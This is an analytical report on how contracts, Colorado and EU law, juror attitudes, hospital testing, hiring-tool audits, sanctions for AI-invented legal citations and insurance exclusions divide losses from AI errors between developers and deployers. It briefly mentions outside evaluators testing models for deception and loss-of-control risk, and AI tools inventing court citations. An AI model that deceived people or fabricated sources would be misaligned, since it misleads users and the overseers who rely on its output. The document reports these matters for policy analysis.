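AECOM paid more than 100 times its fee to settle claims by a bank and the receivers over the Clem7 traffic forecast. A customer of a leading AI developer would struggle to win a comparable payment, because standard contracts limit most of the developer's liability to what the customer paid over the previous year. The deployer bears nearly all other losses. But a contract normally cannot take away the rights of a patient or loan applicant who never signed it, and new laws in Colorado and the European Union also limit how far a contract can shift the cost.

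### What developers promise their customers

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses that use its Claude models, provide the service "as is", with no warranty that its outputs are accurate or complete. The customer must judge whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. OpenAI promises slightly more in its May 2025 services agreement, which warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but not that their output will be accurate. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to online terms, reports that the January 2026 version of the agreement keeps the limit on liability and the cover for intellectual property claims.

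Both contracts contain indemnities, promises to cover the other party's losses from specified claims.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | None | Services match their documentation |
| Claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers | Its inputs, and uses that break certain rules | Its inputs and outputs, its own applications, and uses that break the agreement |
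| Limit on liability | Fees for the previous 12 months | Payments in the previous 12 months |
| Main exceptions to the limit | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct |

A customer may be able to make the developer pay if an output copies someone's book, but has no such promise to rely on if a summary leaves out a patient's allergy. Google Cloud also offers to cover intellectual property claims over its training data and its models' output. Developers have a reason to treat copyright differently, since they chose the training data and the customer usually knows nothing about it. The harm from a wrong summary depends partly on how a hospital uses it. But the developer knows more than the hospital about how often its model makes mistakes, and the contracts give the developer little financial responsibility for them.

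Even the copyright cover is limited. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its service with other companies' technology, which many deployers do. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude cases where the customer ignored the safety features provided or should have known that an output was likely to infringe.

Under the same terms, OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Clinicians who use its healthcare product must verify the output and must not base patient decisions mainly on it. Customers are also responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf, and for supervising those agents in proportion to the possible consequences.

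The contracts therefore assign much of the checking to the deployer, but they don't make it easy. OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to bypass its safety measures, so a hospital that tested those measures by trying to break them might breach the contract unless it had permission. OpenAI can also update its services after the hospital has tested them, and must notify the customer only if an update materially reduces what the services can do. Customers can ask for independent audits of OpenAI's security once a year, but that clause does not cover tests of how often its models make harmful mistakes.

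A published safety claim may not be part of the contract. Under Anthropic's terms, the whole agreement consists of the terms and the documents they incorporate, and safety reports are not listed among those documents. OpenAI's warranty might help a customer if the claim appeared in the product's documentation. A law against deceptive advertising could still apply, as it did when Texas pursued Pieces Technologies, but the state brought that case, not a hospital trying to recover its losses.

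### A year's fees against a large loss

Suppose a hospital group pays a developer $2 million a year, and a fault in the system injures patients, to whom the group owes $100 million. If the usual limit applies, the developer owes the group at most $2 million, or 2 per cent of the loss. To recover even that, the group would have to show that the developer broke a promise or was legally at fault, which is difficult when the contract disclaims accuracy. The developer could also argue that compensation paid to patients is an indirect loss, which both contracts generally exclude.

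A low cap on the developer's liability leaves the deployer with almost all of its incentive to check, provided the deployer has read its contract and expects courts to hold it liable. In the second section's example, a $1 million check was worth $3 million to a deployer that bore the full $100 million of harm. If the developer covers $2 million of that harm, the check is still worth $2.94 million.

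The caps weaken the developer's incentive more. If the same fault harmed every customer, the caps would limit their combined claims to about what those customers pay the developer in a year, however great the harm. The developer would still have its reputation and future sales to protect, and it could face claims from the people injured.

Both contracts also send disputes to private arbitration. The Clem7 lawsuits, by contrast, made public the forecaster's internal email about its assumptions. If a hospital and a developer arbitrated a dispute over a false safety claim, other hospitals that relied on the same claim might never hear about it.

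### How common these terms are

TermScout, a company that rates the fairness of contracts, compared a sample of AI vendors' contracts with those for online software in general. Mack reported the results for Stanford Law School in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*.

| Contract term | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
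| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Only 33 per cent of the AI vendors covered claims over other people's intellectual property. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all cover such claims, so deployers that buy from smaller companies may get less protection than the leading developers' terms suggest.

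Mack does not report how many AI contracts TermScout examined or how it chose them. If it examined 100, the margin of error on the 88 per cent would be about 6 percentage points either way, so the difference from ordinary software could be due to chance. The gap in warranties is much larger and less likely to be due to chance. The figures date from March 2025, according to State of AI, and vendors may have changed their terms since. The figures also don't show the size of the caps, and a cap of ten years' fees would protect a customer much better than a cap of one year's fees.

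Some buyers get better terms. OpenAI's agreement for US federal agencies, which the government approved in April 2026, removes the customer's promise to cover claims against OpenAI. Its liability cap also does not apply to injury or death caused by the seller's negligence. Bargaining power may have little to do with this, because US law generally prevents federal agencies from promising to cover unlimited losses. But the agreement shows that OpenAI will sell its services without those protections. A private hospital group could ask for the same exception for injuries, though a small clinic that accepts the online terms probably has little chance of getting it.

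### People who never signed the contract

A contract divides losses between the companies that sign it and normally binds no one else. A patient can sue the hospital, the developer or both, and the developer cannot use the contract's liability cap against the patient. The patient must still establish a legal claim, which may be harder against a distant developer than against the hospital that treated them.

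After a court decides what each company owes patients, the contract can still change who pays. In the earlier example, suppose a jury puts 70 per cent of the fault on the hospital group and 30 per cent on the developer, so the hospital owes patients $70 million and the developer owes them $30 million. If the hospital built its own application on OpenAI's model, it has promised to cover claims against OpenAI related to that application. OpenAI could ask the hospital to reimburse the $30 million, which would leave the hospital paying the full $100 million. The request might fail, because courts often read such promises narrowly when the company seeking reimbursement contributed to the harm through its own negligence.

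The cap does not apply to this indemnity, so the developer may be able to recover an unlimited amount from the hospital, while the hospital can usually recover no more than a year's fees from the developer for a harmful mistake. In the checking rule, the indemnity raises the hospital's share of the harm from 70 to 100 per cent and the value of the check from $2.1 million to $3 million, but a deployer that has never read the indemnity will not respond to it.

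### Colorado's rules on fault

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) prevents some of this shifting. The act covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public services. It is due to apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A lawsuit by the developer xAI was pending when the governor signed the act in May 2026 and could have delayed that date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

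The act's liability section applies to claims under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws. A court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed to the violation. The act creates no new right to sue and does not itself make either company pay the other's share.

Suppose a bank uses a developer's system to screen loan applications, and a court awards $10 million to applicants whom the system unlawfully disadvantaged. If the developer was 60 per cent at fault, it owes $6 million and the bank owes $4 million. An ordinary indemnity might have required the bank to reimburse the developer, but the act voids any clause that protects either company from damages for its own part in the discrimination. Because of this rule, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

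The act's effect on caps is less clear. It also voids clauses that in effect hold a party harmless, and a cap might do that if the bank paid the applicants and then claimed the developer's share. But the act leaves other commercial terms between businesses alone, so courts will probably have to decide which rule applies. Both companies may still insure themselves against these claims.

A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. If the bank used the loan system to choose employees, and the developer had never offered it for that purpose, the bank alone would be responsible. The developer may also keep an indemnity for such unintended uses if it has given the bank the documentation the act requires. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* concludes that developers need to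 describe their intended uses clearly.

This could tempt a developer to approve very few uses in its documentation and leave the risk of all others to its customers. But the act's list of uses limits this tactic, so a developer that advertises its system for lending cannot escape liability just by omitting lending from its documentation.

The act should at least give deployers more information. Developers must tell them about a system's known limitations and harmful uses, describe the kinds of data it was trained on and explain how to monitor it. They must also give notice of material updates, so that deployers know when a system has changed since they tested it. The act does not require anyone to look for limitations that the developer does not know about. The law it replaced would have required deployers of high-risk systems to carry out impact assessments, so Colorado has dropped a direct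 duty to check and now relies more on the threat of liability.

Dividing damages by fault could make a check worthwhile even when it finds nothing. Suppose a court would assign 50 per cent of the fault to a bank that took the developer's word, but 20 per cent to a bank that had tested the system for bias. On a $10 million award, testing would save the bank $3 million, even if the test missed the problem. If the chance of such an award is 5 per cent, the expected saving is $150,000. As under Shavell's negligence rule, the test would only have to satisfy the court. Nobody yet knows how Colorado's courts will treat a deployer's failure to check.

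The act would do little to help the patient whose summary omits an allergy. It excludes many tools that only summarise information for a person to review, and its liability rules cover discrimination, not medical injury.

### The EU's revised product rules

A patient in the European Union may have a stronger claim against the developer. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985, requires injured people to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must write the directive into their own laws. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products generally stay under the previous rules.

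The directive counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*), and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer (DataGuidance, *EU*). If a company builds a medical product on someone else's model and the product harms a patient, the patient can claim against the company, and also against the model's developer if a defect in the model made the product defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its authorised representative or the importer can be liable, so the patient may not have to pursue a company abroad.

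A hospital that only uses an AI system is not normally liable under the directive, though national laws on negligence and medical treatment still apply to it. A hospital may become liable as a manufacturer if it develops a system for its own use, or substantially modifies one and then puts it into service.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property was used only for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used professionally. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital that loses money because of a faulty system must still rely on its contract. Individuals cannot claim for financial loss on its own, breaches of privacy or discrimination, so a rejected loan applicant with a case in Colorado would have none under the directive.

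No contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person, so a $2 million cap would not protect a developer that owed patients $100 million. The developer also cannot reduce what it owes a patient by showing that the hospital was careless too, though it can seek a contribution from others afterwards under national law.

That protection does not stop the companies from agreeing on who finally bears the cost. The developer may have to pay the patient in full, then claim the money back from the deployer under an indemnity if national law allows it. The directive mainly ensures that such agreements do not leave the patient without compensation, whereas Colorado voids some of them even between the two companies. In both places, the deployer's final share may depend on its contract, but in Colorado the contract cannot relieve the developer of responsibility for its own discrimination.

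The directive increases the financial risk for developers more than for deployers. A hospital that expects the developer to pay injured patients has less reason to test the system itself, unless national law or an indemnity shifts the loss back to the hospital. The developer has more reason to make sure its safety claims are true. Since it can check them once for all its customers, this may be better for patients than thousands of separate checks. Tsoy's finding that the division of liability does not matter would not apply if customers cannot tell how safe the system is.

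The directive does not treat information as a product, so courts will have to decide when a wrong answer from an AI system is a defect in the software. Patients may also struggle to prove a defect in a complex model. To help them, the directive requires companies to disclose relevant evidence in some cases, and courts can presume that a product was defective if its manufacturer refuses.

### How jurors might divide the fault

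In the United States, juries often decide how much fault each party bears. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people might do this when an AI system is involved. They gave 199 Americans, recruited online, two of four short cases each, about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that provided the AI system and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

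Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. When they could no longer blame it, they often did not move its whole share to the company. One participant first assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 per cent to the company, 35 per cent to the user and 15 per cent to the AI system. Moving the system's share to the company would have raised the company's to 55 per cent, but the participant instead gave the company 30 per cent, the user 45 per cent and the victim 25 per cent. For a $100,000 injury, the company would owe $30,000 instead of $55,000, and the victim would recover at most $75,000 instead of $90,000.

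In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI system (73 per cent), the victim, the user or both took on part of its share. Some increase is expected, because removing one party leaves more blame for the others. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this by scaling up the original shares in proportion, the victim or user still took on extra blame in only 26 of 95 judgements (27 per cent). The lower figure is better evidence that people excuse the company. However, people may change their answers slightly for no particular reason when asked the same question twice, and the comparison does not separate this from a response to the new instruction.

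The participants each read a paragraph on a screen, heard no witnesses or lawyers, and did not discuss the case with other jurors. A real jury would also not normally begin by assigning fault to the software. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to actual verdicts, but they suggest that a developer or deployer may not have to bear all the blame that people assign to "the AI".

The study treats the hospital and the developer as a single company, on the grounds that they can divide liability by contract, so it doesn't show how a jury would divide fault between them. Where doctors use a developer's chatbot directly, the hospital may be closer to the study's user, who often received some of the system's blame. A deployer has to guess how a court will divide fault before it can work out what its contract will cost, whereas a lender to a toll road could read in its contract who would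 bear a shortfall in traffic, even if a rescue later changed the result.

Nguyen and colleagues asked participants which parties had a duty to prevent the harm and which were able to. Among parties that had contributed to the harm unintentionally, participants gave those with more of these two qualities at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons. Shuffling the shares at random would have produced this result in about 58 per cent. Developers' standard terms make customers responsible for reviewing outputs, and a deployer with a technical team has some ability to do so. A jury that reasoned the same way as the participants could assign more fault to a deployer that had accepted this responsibility and then checked nothing.

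## Whether AI deployers check safety claims

Standard AI contracts make the deployer responsible for judging a system's output and for most of the loss if that output causes harm. If the risk of losing money were enough to make deployers check safety claims, they should already be testing the systems they buy. Surveys of hospitals, an audit of New York City's law on hiring tools, and court records of lawyers who filed AI-invented citations provide some evidence of whether they do. None of it compares deployers that would have to pay for harm with similar deployers that would not, so it is better evidence of how much checking happens than of what causes it.

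### Hospitals that test models on their own patients

Many hospitals use models that predict, for example, how likely a patient is to develop sepsis or miss an appointment. A model that works well in one hospital may work badly in another with different patients. Experts therefore consider it essential to test a model on the hospital's own data, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

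In a 2025 *Health Affairs* study, Paige Nong and colleagues used a 2023 national survey to measure how many US hospitals test their predictive models. About 65 per cent of hospitals used such models. Of those, 61 per cent had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent for bias, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Hospitals were more likely to test if they built their own tools, had higher profit margins or belonged to a health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

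The checking rule in the second section predicts some of this, because a large health system can spread the cost of a test over more patients and has more assets to lose in a lawsuit. But large, profitable systems also employ more people who know how to run a test. The survey can't separate the two explanations.

Testing had become more common by the 2024 survey. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6 to 70.7 per cent in a year, and the share testing for bias rose from 45 to 56.9 per cent. But the share that did not know who had developed their models also rose, from 1.0 to 16.8 per cent. A hospital that does not know who built a model can hardly ask for the evidence behind it, though a change that large in one year may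 partly reflect how people answered the survey.

In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same 2024 survey to see whether hospitals that tested their predictive models were quicker or slower to adopt generative AI, which writes text such as clinical notes. They counted how many of three checks each hospital ran on most or all of its predictive models: testing for accuracy, testing for bias, and monitoring after deployment.

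| Checks on most or all models | Share of hospitals | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, no plans or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 28.2% | 19.4% | 52.3% |
| One | 9.7% | 61.1% | 17.6% | 21.3% |
| Two | 11.0% | 55.0% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| All three | 46.7% | 40.2% | 40.2% | 19.6% |

The first row overstates the neglect, because a hospital that had tested only some of its models counts as having done none of the checks. The last row covers hospitals that used generative AI or planned to within a year. Those that did all three checks were about 12 percentage points less likely to have started using it than those that did one, after adjusting for other differences. Everson and colleagues think the more careful hospitals may have wanted better evidence first. If so, their caution affected a decision, as scrutiny should, but only the decision about when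 to start.

But the hospitals that did none of the checks were also slow, probably for different reasons. A hospital's software supplier also seems to have mattered more than the hospital's testing. Among hospitals that used generative AI or planned to within a year, those with predictive models from their electronic records supplier were 22 percentage points more likely to have started using it than those whose models all came from elsewhere.

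Only about half of the hospitals answered the survey, and one person answered for each. Respondents reported whether their hospital had tested its models, but not how thorough the tests were or whether the hospital had ever rejected a model as a result. A hospital that ran a quick comparison on 50 patients and one that spent six months on a trial could give the same answer.

Hospitals' use of generative AI has grown quickly since these figures on testing were collected. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77 per cent of hospitals used it in 2025. That figure includes tools outside the electronic records system, which the 2024 survey left out. Use of tools inside the records system rose from 31.5 to 61 per cent. About a quarter of hospitals used AI to summarise patients' charts when transferring their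 care, a task similar to that of the product in the Texas case. The paper covers adoption but not testing, so the figures on testing still describe predictive models in 2024.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen job candidates with certain automated tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates (Langley, 2026, in *NYC Local Law 144*). *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, notes that the audits cover only disparate impact by race and gender, meaning whether a tool's results favour some racial or gender groups over others.

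Cornell University researchers found early on that few employers had disclosed using such tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. But the number of disclosures is a poor measure of how many employers refused to check. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs qualify. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the law, or might be breaking the law. Many employers also did not record applicants' race and gender, so they lacked the data for an audit even if they wanted one.

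An audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 is more informative, because it re-examined companies that the city had reviewed. Among 32 companies, the city had found one possible violation, and the state's auditors found 17 more that it had missed (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). According to the Comptroller's statement, the city had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that disclosed nothing (republished by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The city has agreed to most of the audit's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

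With enforcement this weak, an employer has little financial reason to comply. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and the city catches one violation in 18, which was its rate among these companies if all the possible violations were real. Skipping the audit would then save money on average unless the penalty exceeded $360,000. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation and rise for later ones.

Local Law 144 requires employers to commission an audit but doesn't make them liable for harm. The penalty for a missing audit is the same whether the employer's tool discriminated against thousands of people or nobody, and an employer meets the audit requirement by having one on file, even if it learned little from it. The law is therefore a fair test of what happens when a government orders checks and rarely looks for violations, but it is weak evidence of what employers would do if they expected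 to compensate every applicant their tools had wronged.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

A lawyer who relies on AI and cites a nonexistent case in a brief can lose money, clients and the right to practise. Checking a citation is also very easy, because the lawyer only has to look up the case. If the risk of loss reliably made people verify AI output, it should do so here.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about fake legal content generated by AI. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in the database in about May 2025. By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The first widely publicised case came in 2023, when a New York court fined lawyers $5,000. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025)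 expected the publicity to stop other lawyers from repeating the mistake, but later called that assumption naive.

The total overstates the number of lawyers involved. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries in October 2026 and found 885 from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Cases involving lawyers still rose steeply, from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

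This rise does not prove that sanctions failed. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs written with AI in one year and 100,000 the next, while the share containing an invented case falls from 2 to 1 per cent and the share of those that courts catch rises from 10 to 30 per cent. The database would grow by 20 cases in the first year and 300 in the second, even though the error rate had halved. Nobody knows the real numbers, because the database covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few less certain cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* states that it does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings.

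Scientists also cited nonexistent references as AI spread, although courts rarely penalise them for it. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that at least 146,932 references from 2025 alone did not exist. Growing use of AI could therefore explain much of the rise in court cases, regardless of how sanctions affected lawyers' behaviour.

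The number of new court cases has recently fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools. Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but at most 117 of them date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 are older. Sanctions may have helped too, but the number of cases can't show whether they did, whether it rises or falls.

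The usual penalty is also small. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries, with a median of $3,000. If checking every citation in a brief takes a lawyer an hour worth $300, a $3,000 penalty justifies the work only if the chance of being caught with an invented case is above 10 per cent. A 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that research tools sold to lawyers gave false answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time, but not every false answer is an invented case, and courts do not catch every invented case. A lawyer who considered only the typical fine might therefore take the risk.

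Some lawyers have lost far more than that. The largest figure in Vaquill's US count is about $110,000, and a Canadian lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs (Law Times, *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026). In June 2026, a US appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months, and in November the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer (So, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*, 2026).

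Courts do not always punish everyone who could have checked a brief. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

In another case, a court fined the chairman of a law firm's AI subcommittee $2,500 but spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Brinsa recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that when the lawyer learned quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He knew about the risk, had been told of the error and could have opened the decisions, so his problem was clearly not a lack of access or training.

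### Whether accountability makes people verify

An experiment could settle much of this by giving two groups the same AI output and making only one group pay for the errors it misses. Many experiments have tested information instead of penalties. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists studies in which researchers gave people general warnings, descriptions of how an AI system tends to fail, or explanations of its answers, and measured how often they relied on wrong output. Those studies can help a deployer design a better interface for its staff, but they don't show whether the threat of paying makes people check more carefully.

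*Confirmation bias* (2025) used a design closer to what is needed. Participants questioned an AI assistant, and the researchers planned to have a second assistant imitate the participants' methods to catch the first one's mistakes. They told one group that participants would each earn £6 if imitating them raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, and did not mention money to the other group. This isolates the effect of a small reward for useful checking. A hospital that could be sued has much more at stake, but it may expect a lawsuit to come years later or not at all.

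Interviews and surveys give some evidence that accountability matters. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), workers at small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria said they checked AI output when they would have to defend it to someone else. A sales and marketing lead looked up references even for answers that seemed "quite correct". These are self-reports, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

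*Alignment Debt* (2025) measures how checking varies with doubt, but not with penalties. In a survey of about 410 AI users, 84.6 per cent said they checked output against other sources. The share was 91.5 per cent among people who had problems with the reliability of the output and 80.8 per cent among the rest, a gap of about 11 percentage points and a statistically weak association. In terms of the checking rule, people check more when they think a claim is more likely to be false.

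As AI improves, the penalty needed to make checking its work worthwhile rises. Suppose a doctor's time for reading one summary costs a hospital $5. If one summary in 100 contains a serious error, a penalty of $500 for each missed error is enough to make reading worthwhile. If the rate falls to one in 10,000, the penalty has to rise to $50,000. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a similar finding by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep human supervisors vigilant increases as AI becomes more accurate. It adds that inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare errors, so even a doctor who reads every summary may miss a serious one.

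### What a deployer can test

A hospital can test a system itself by running it on old records whose correct summaries it knows, comparing the errors for different groups of patients, and repeating the test when the developer changes the system. It can also watch how its staff use the output, which the developer usually cannot. This local knowledge is the best argument for making deployers check, because a model's error rate in Houston may be a poor guide to its error rate at a clinic with different patients and record-keeping.

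Rare failures are much harder to find. If a trial on 500 records turns up no severe errors, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 600 per 100,000. Pieces Technologies had advertised a rate below 1 per 100,000. To support a claim like that, about 600 hospitals would each have to run such a trial, using the same version of the system on similar records, and find no severe errors.

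Deployers also depend on developers for information about how a model was made. In its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave OpenAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires training data. The rating drew on documents for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. A hospital could not tell from such a disclosure whether a model had learned from records like its own. It normally cannot see a developer's unpublished evaluations either, so it cannot tell whether the published results are typical or the best of many.

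### What outside evaluators can see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, can examine them much more closely than a customer can. In early 2026 it assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

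For a separate review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026)). METR expected the public report to change in line with its updated review. A hospital reading the original report could not have asked those questions.

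This access continued through the year. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both in partnership with the developer. OpenAI has supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4.

| | Deployer | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the deployer's own cases | Can test | Usually does not test |
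| Unreleased models and raw reasoning | No access | Some access |
| Unpublished internal reviews | No access | Some access |
| Loss if the safety claim is false | Compensation and lost business | Mainly reputation |

Evaluators are in some ways like the technical advisers who inspect a road for its lenders, but they do not work for the deployers who will rely on the system. The evaluator METR takes no payment for its assessments, so it does not have the conflict of interest of an adviser whose fee depends on the deal. However, it still needs AI companies to cooperate by giving it access, and it loses no money if a system harms a hospital's patient.

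Evaluators also mostly look for dangers other than the ones that concern deployers. OpenAI's outside testers examined GPT-5 for abilities and behaviors such as deception, offensive hacking and planning laboratory work. A hospital mainly needs to know how often a summary leaves out an allergy, which even a very good evaluation of hacking ability does not measure. Developers could give outside evaluators similar access to test for ordinary errors on behalf of many hospitals at once.

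### Unable or unwilling

Liability can make an unwilling deployer check safety claims, but it cannot give a deployer access to a developer's files. The lawyers are the clearest case of deployers who could have checked but did not. Some may not have known that AI invents cases, though that was more excusable in 2023 than in 2026. New York's employers are harder to classify, because those that never recorded applicants' race and gender could not have produced an audit from their own data, but could have started recording this information.

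Small hospitals are the hardest to classify, because having little money leaves them both without data scientists and with less to lose in court. Offering some of them free testing by an outside team could show why they don't check safety claims. If they accepted and acted on the results, cost or lack of skill had probably been holding them back, and greater liability would have been a poor remedy. If they declined, they may have preferred not to know, since a bad result could oblige them to give up a useful system and could later be used as evidence against them.

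## Insurance, insolvency and where large AI losses would fall

A small clinic that is liable for AI harm can lose only what it owns, so someone else bears most of a large loss. Suppose a clinic has $2 million in assets and liability insurance that covers up to $5 million, and pays $50,000 a year for an AI system that summarises patients' records. A fault in the system causes $20 million of injuries, and a court holds the clinic liable for all of them.

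| Who bears the loss | If the insurance covers AI | If the insurance excludes AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, up to its liability cap | $0.05 million | $0.05 million |
| Insurer | $5 million | Nothing |
| Clinic | $2 million | $2 million |
| Injured patients | $12.95 million | $17.95 million |

The developer's share is the maximum allowed under a cap of one year's fees, and the clinic would still have to show that the developer owed it anything. Some of the patients' share may reach taxpayers even if no government decides to rescue anyone, for example if a public health programme pays for the patients' treatment.

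Patients can recover more by also suing the developer. Suppose the insurance excludes AI and the court assigns 30 per cent of the fault to the developer, which then owes patients $6 million. If the clinic has agreed to indemnify the developer, the developer can claim that $6 million from the clinic, while patients claim the other $14 million. The clinic's $2 million pays 10 cents on the dollar, so patients get $1.4 million from the clinic and $7.4 million in total, compared with $8 million without the indemnity. Where the law lets victims collect a whole award from any party at fault, they could recover the full $20 million from the developer.

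The clinic's small assets also limit its reason to check the system (the judgment-proof problem). If, as in the second section, there is a 5 per cent chance that the safety claim is false and a 60 per cent chance that a check would reveal this, a check is worth at most $60,000 to this clinic, however many patients a fault might injure. An AI exclusion raises the value of a check only for moderate harms. If injuries cost $4 million, an insured clinic would lose nothing, while a clinic without AI cover would lose its $2 million. If they cost $20 million, the clinic would lose everything with or without cover, so the exclusion would only leave patients $5 million worse off.

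### Exclusions in ordinary policies

American insurers have been getting permission to exclude AI-related harm from coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for many US policies, has published three exclusions for generative AI. Its parent company, Verisk, described them for Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The broadest removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) caused by generative AI. The second removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes coverage for bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

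Some insurers have written their own versions. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Under that wording, a business could lose cover for a claim because the person suing it alleged that AI was involved, even if it was not.

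More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests. These figures do not show how many policies contain the exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained permission but told regulators it had no current plans to use it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that the filings probably meant insurers would adopt the exclusions soon.

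Another widely used figure overstates the withdrawal of cover. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, compared 14 AI risks with eight kinds of corporate policy and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. If every risk were insurable under only one kind of policy, 98 combinations would still count as excluded. In October 2025, when the association published its table, injuries and property damage from AI defects were still insurable under general and product liability policies. The new standard exclusions, the first of which took effect in January 2026, can remove that cover.

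A clinic's malpractice policy would normally cover its treatment errors, so the three standard exclusions may affect it less than they affect a shop or a manufacturer. However, CSIS reports that insurers are also adding exclusions to policies for professional errors.

For now, many deployers probably have cover for AI losses that their insurers have not priced. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that did not mention AI. An insurer that has not asked about AI cannot offer careful deployers a discount, and adding an AI exclusion removes the cover without introducing a discount.

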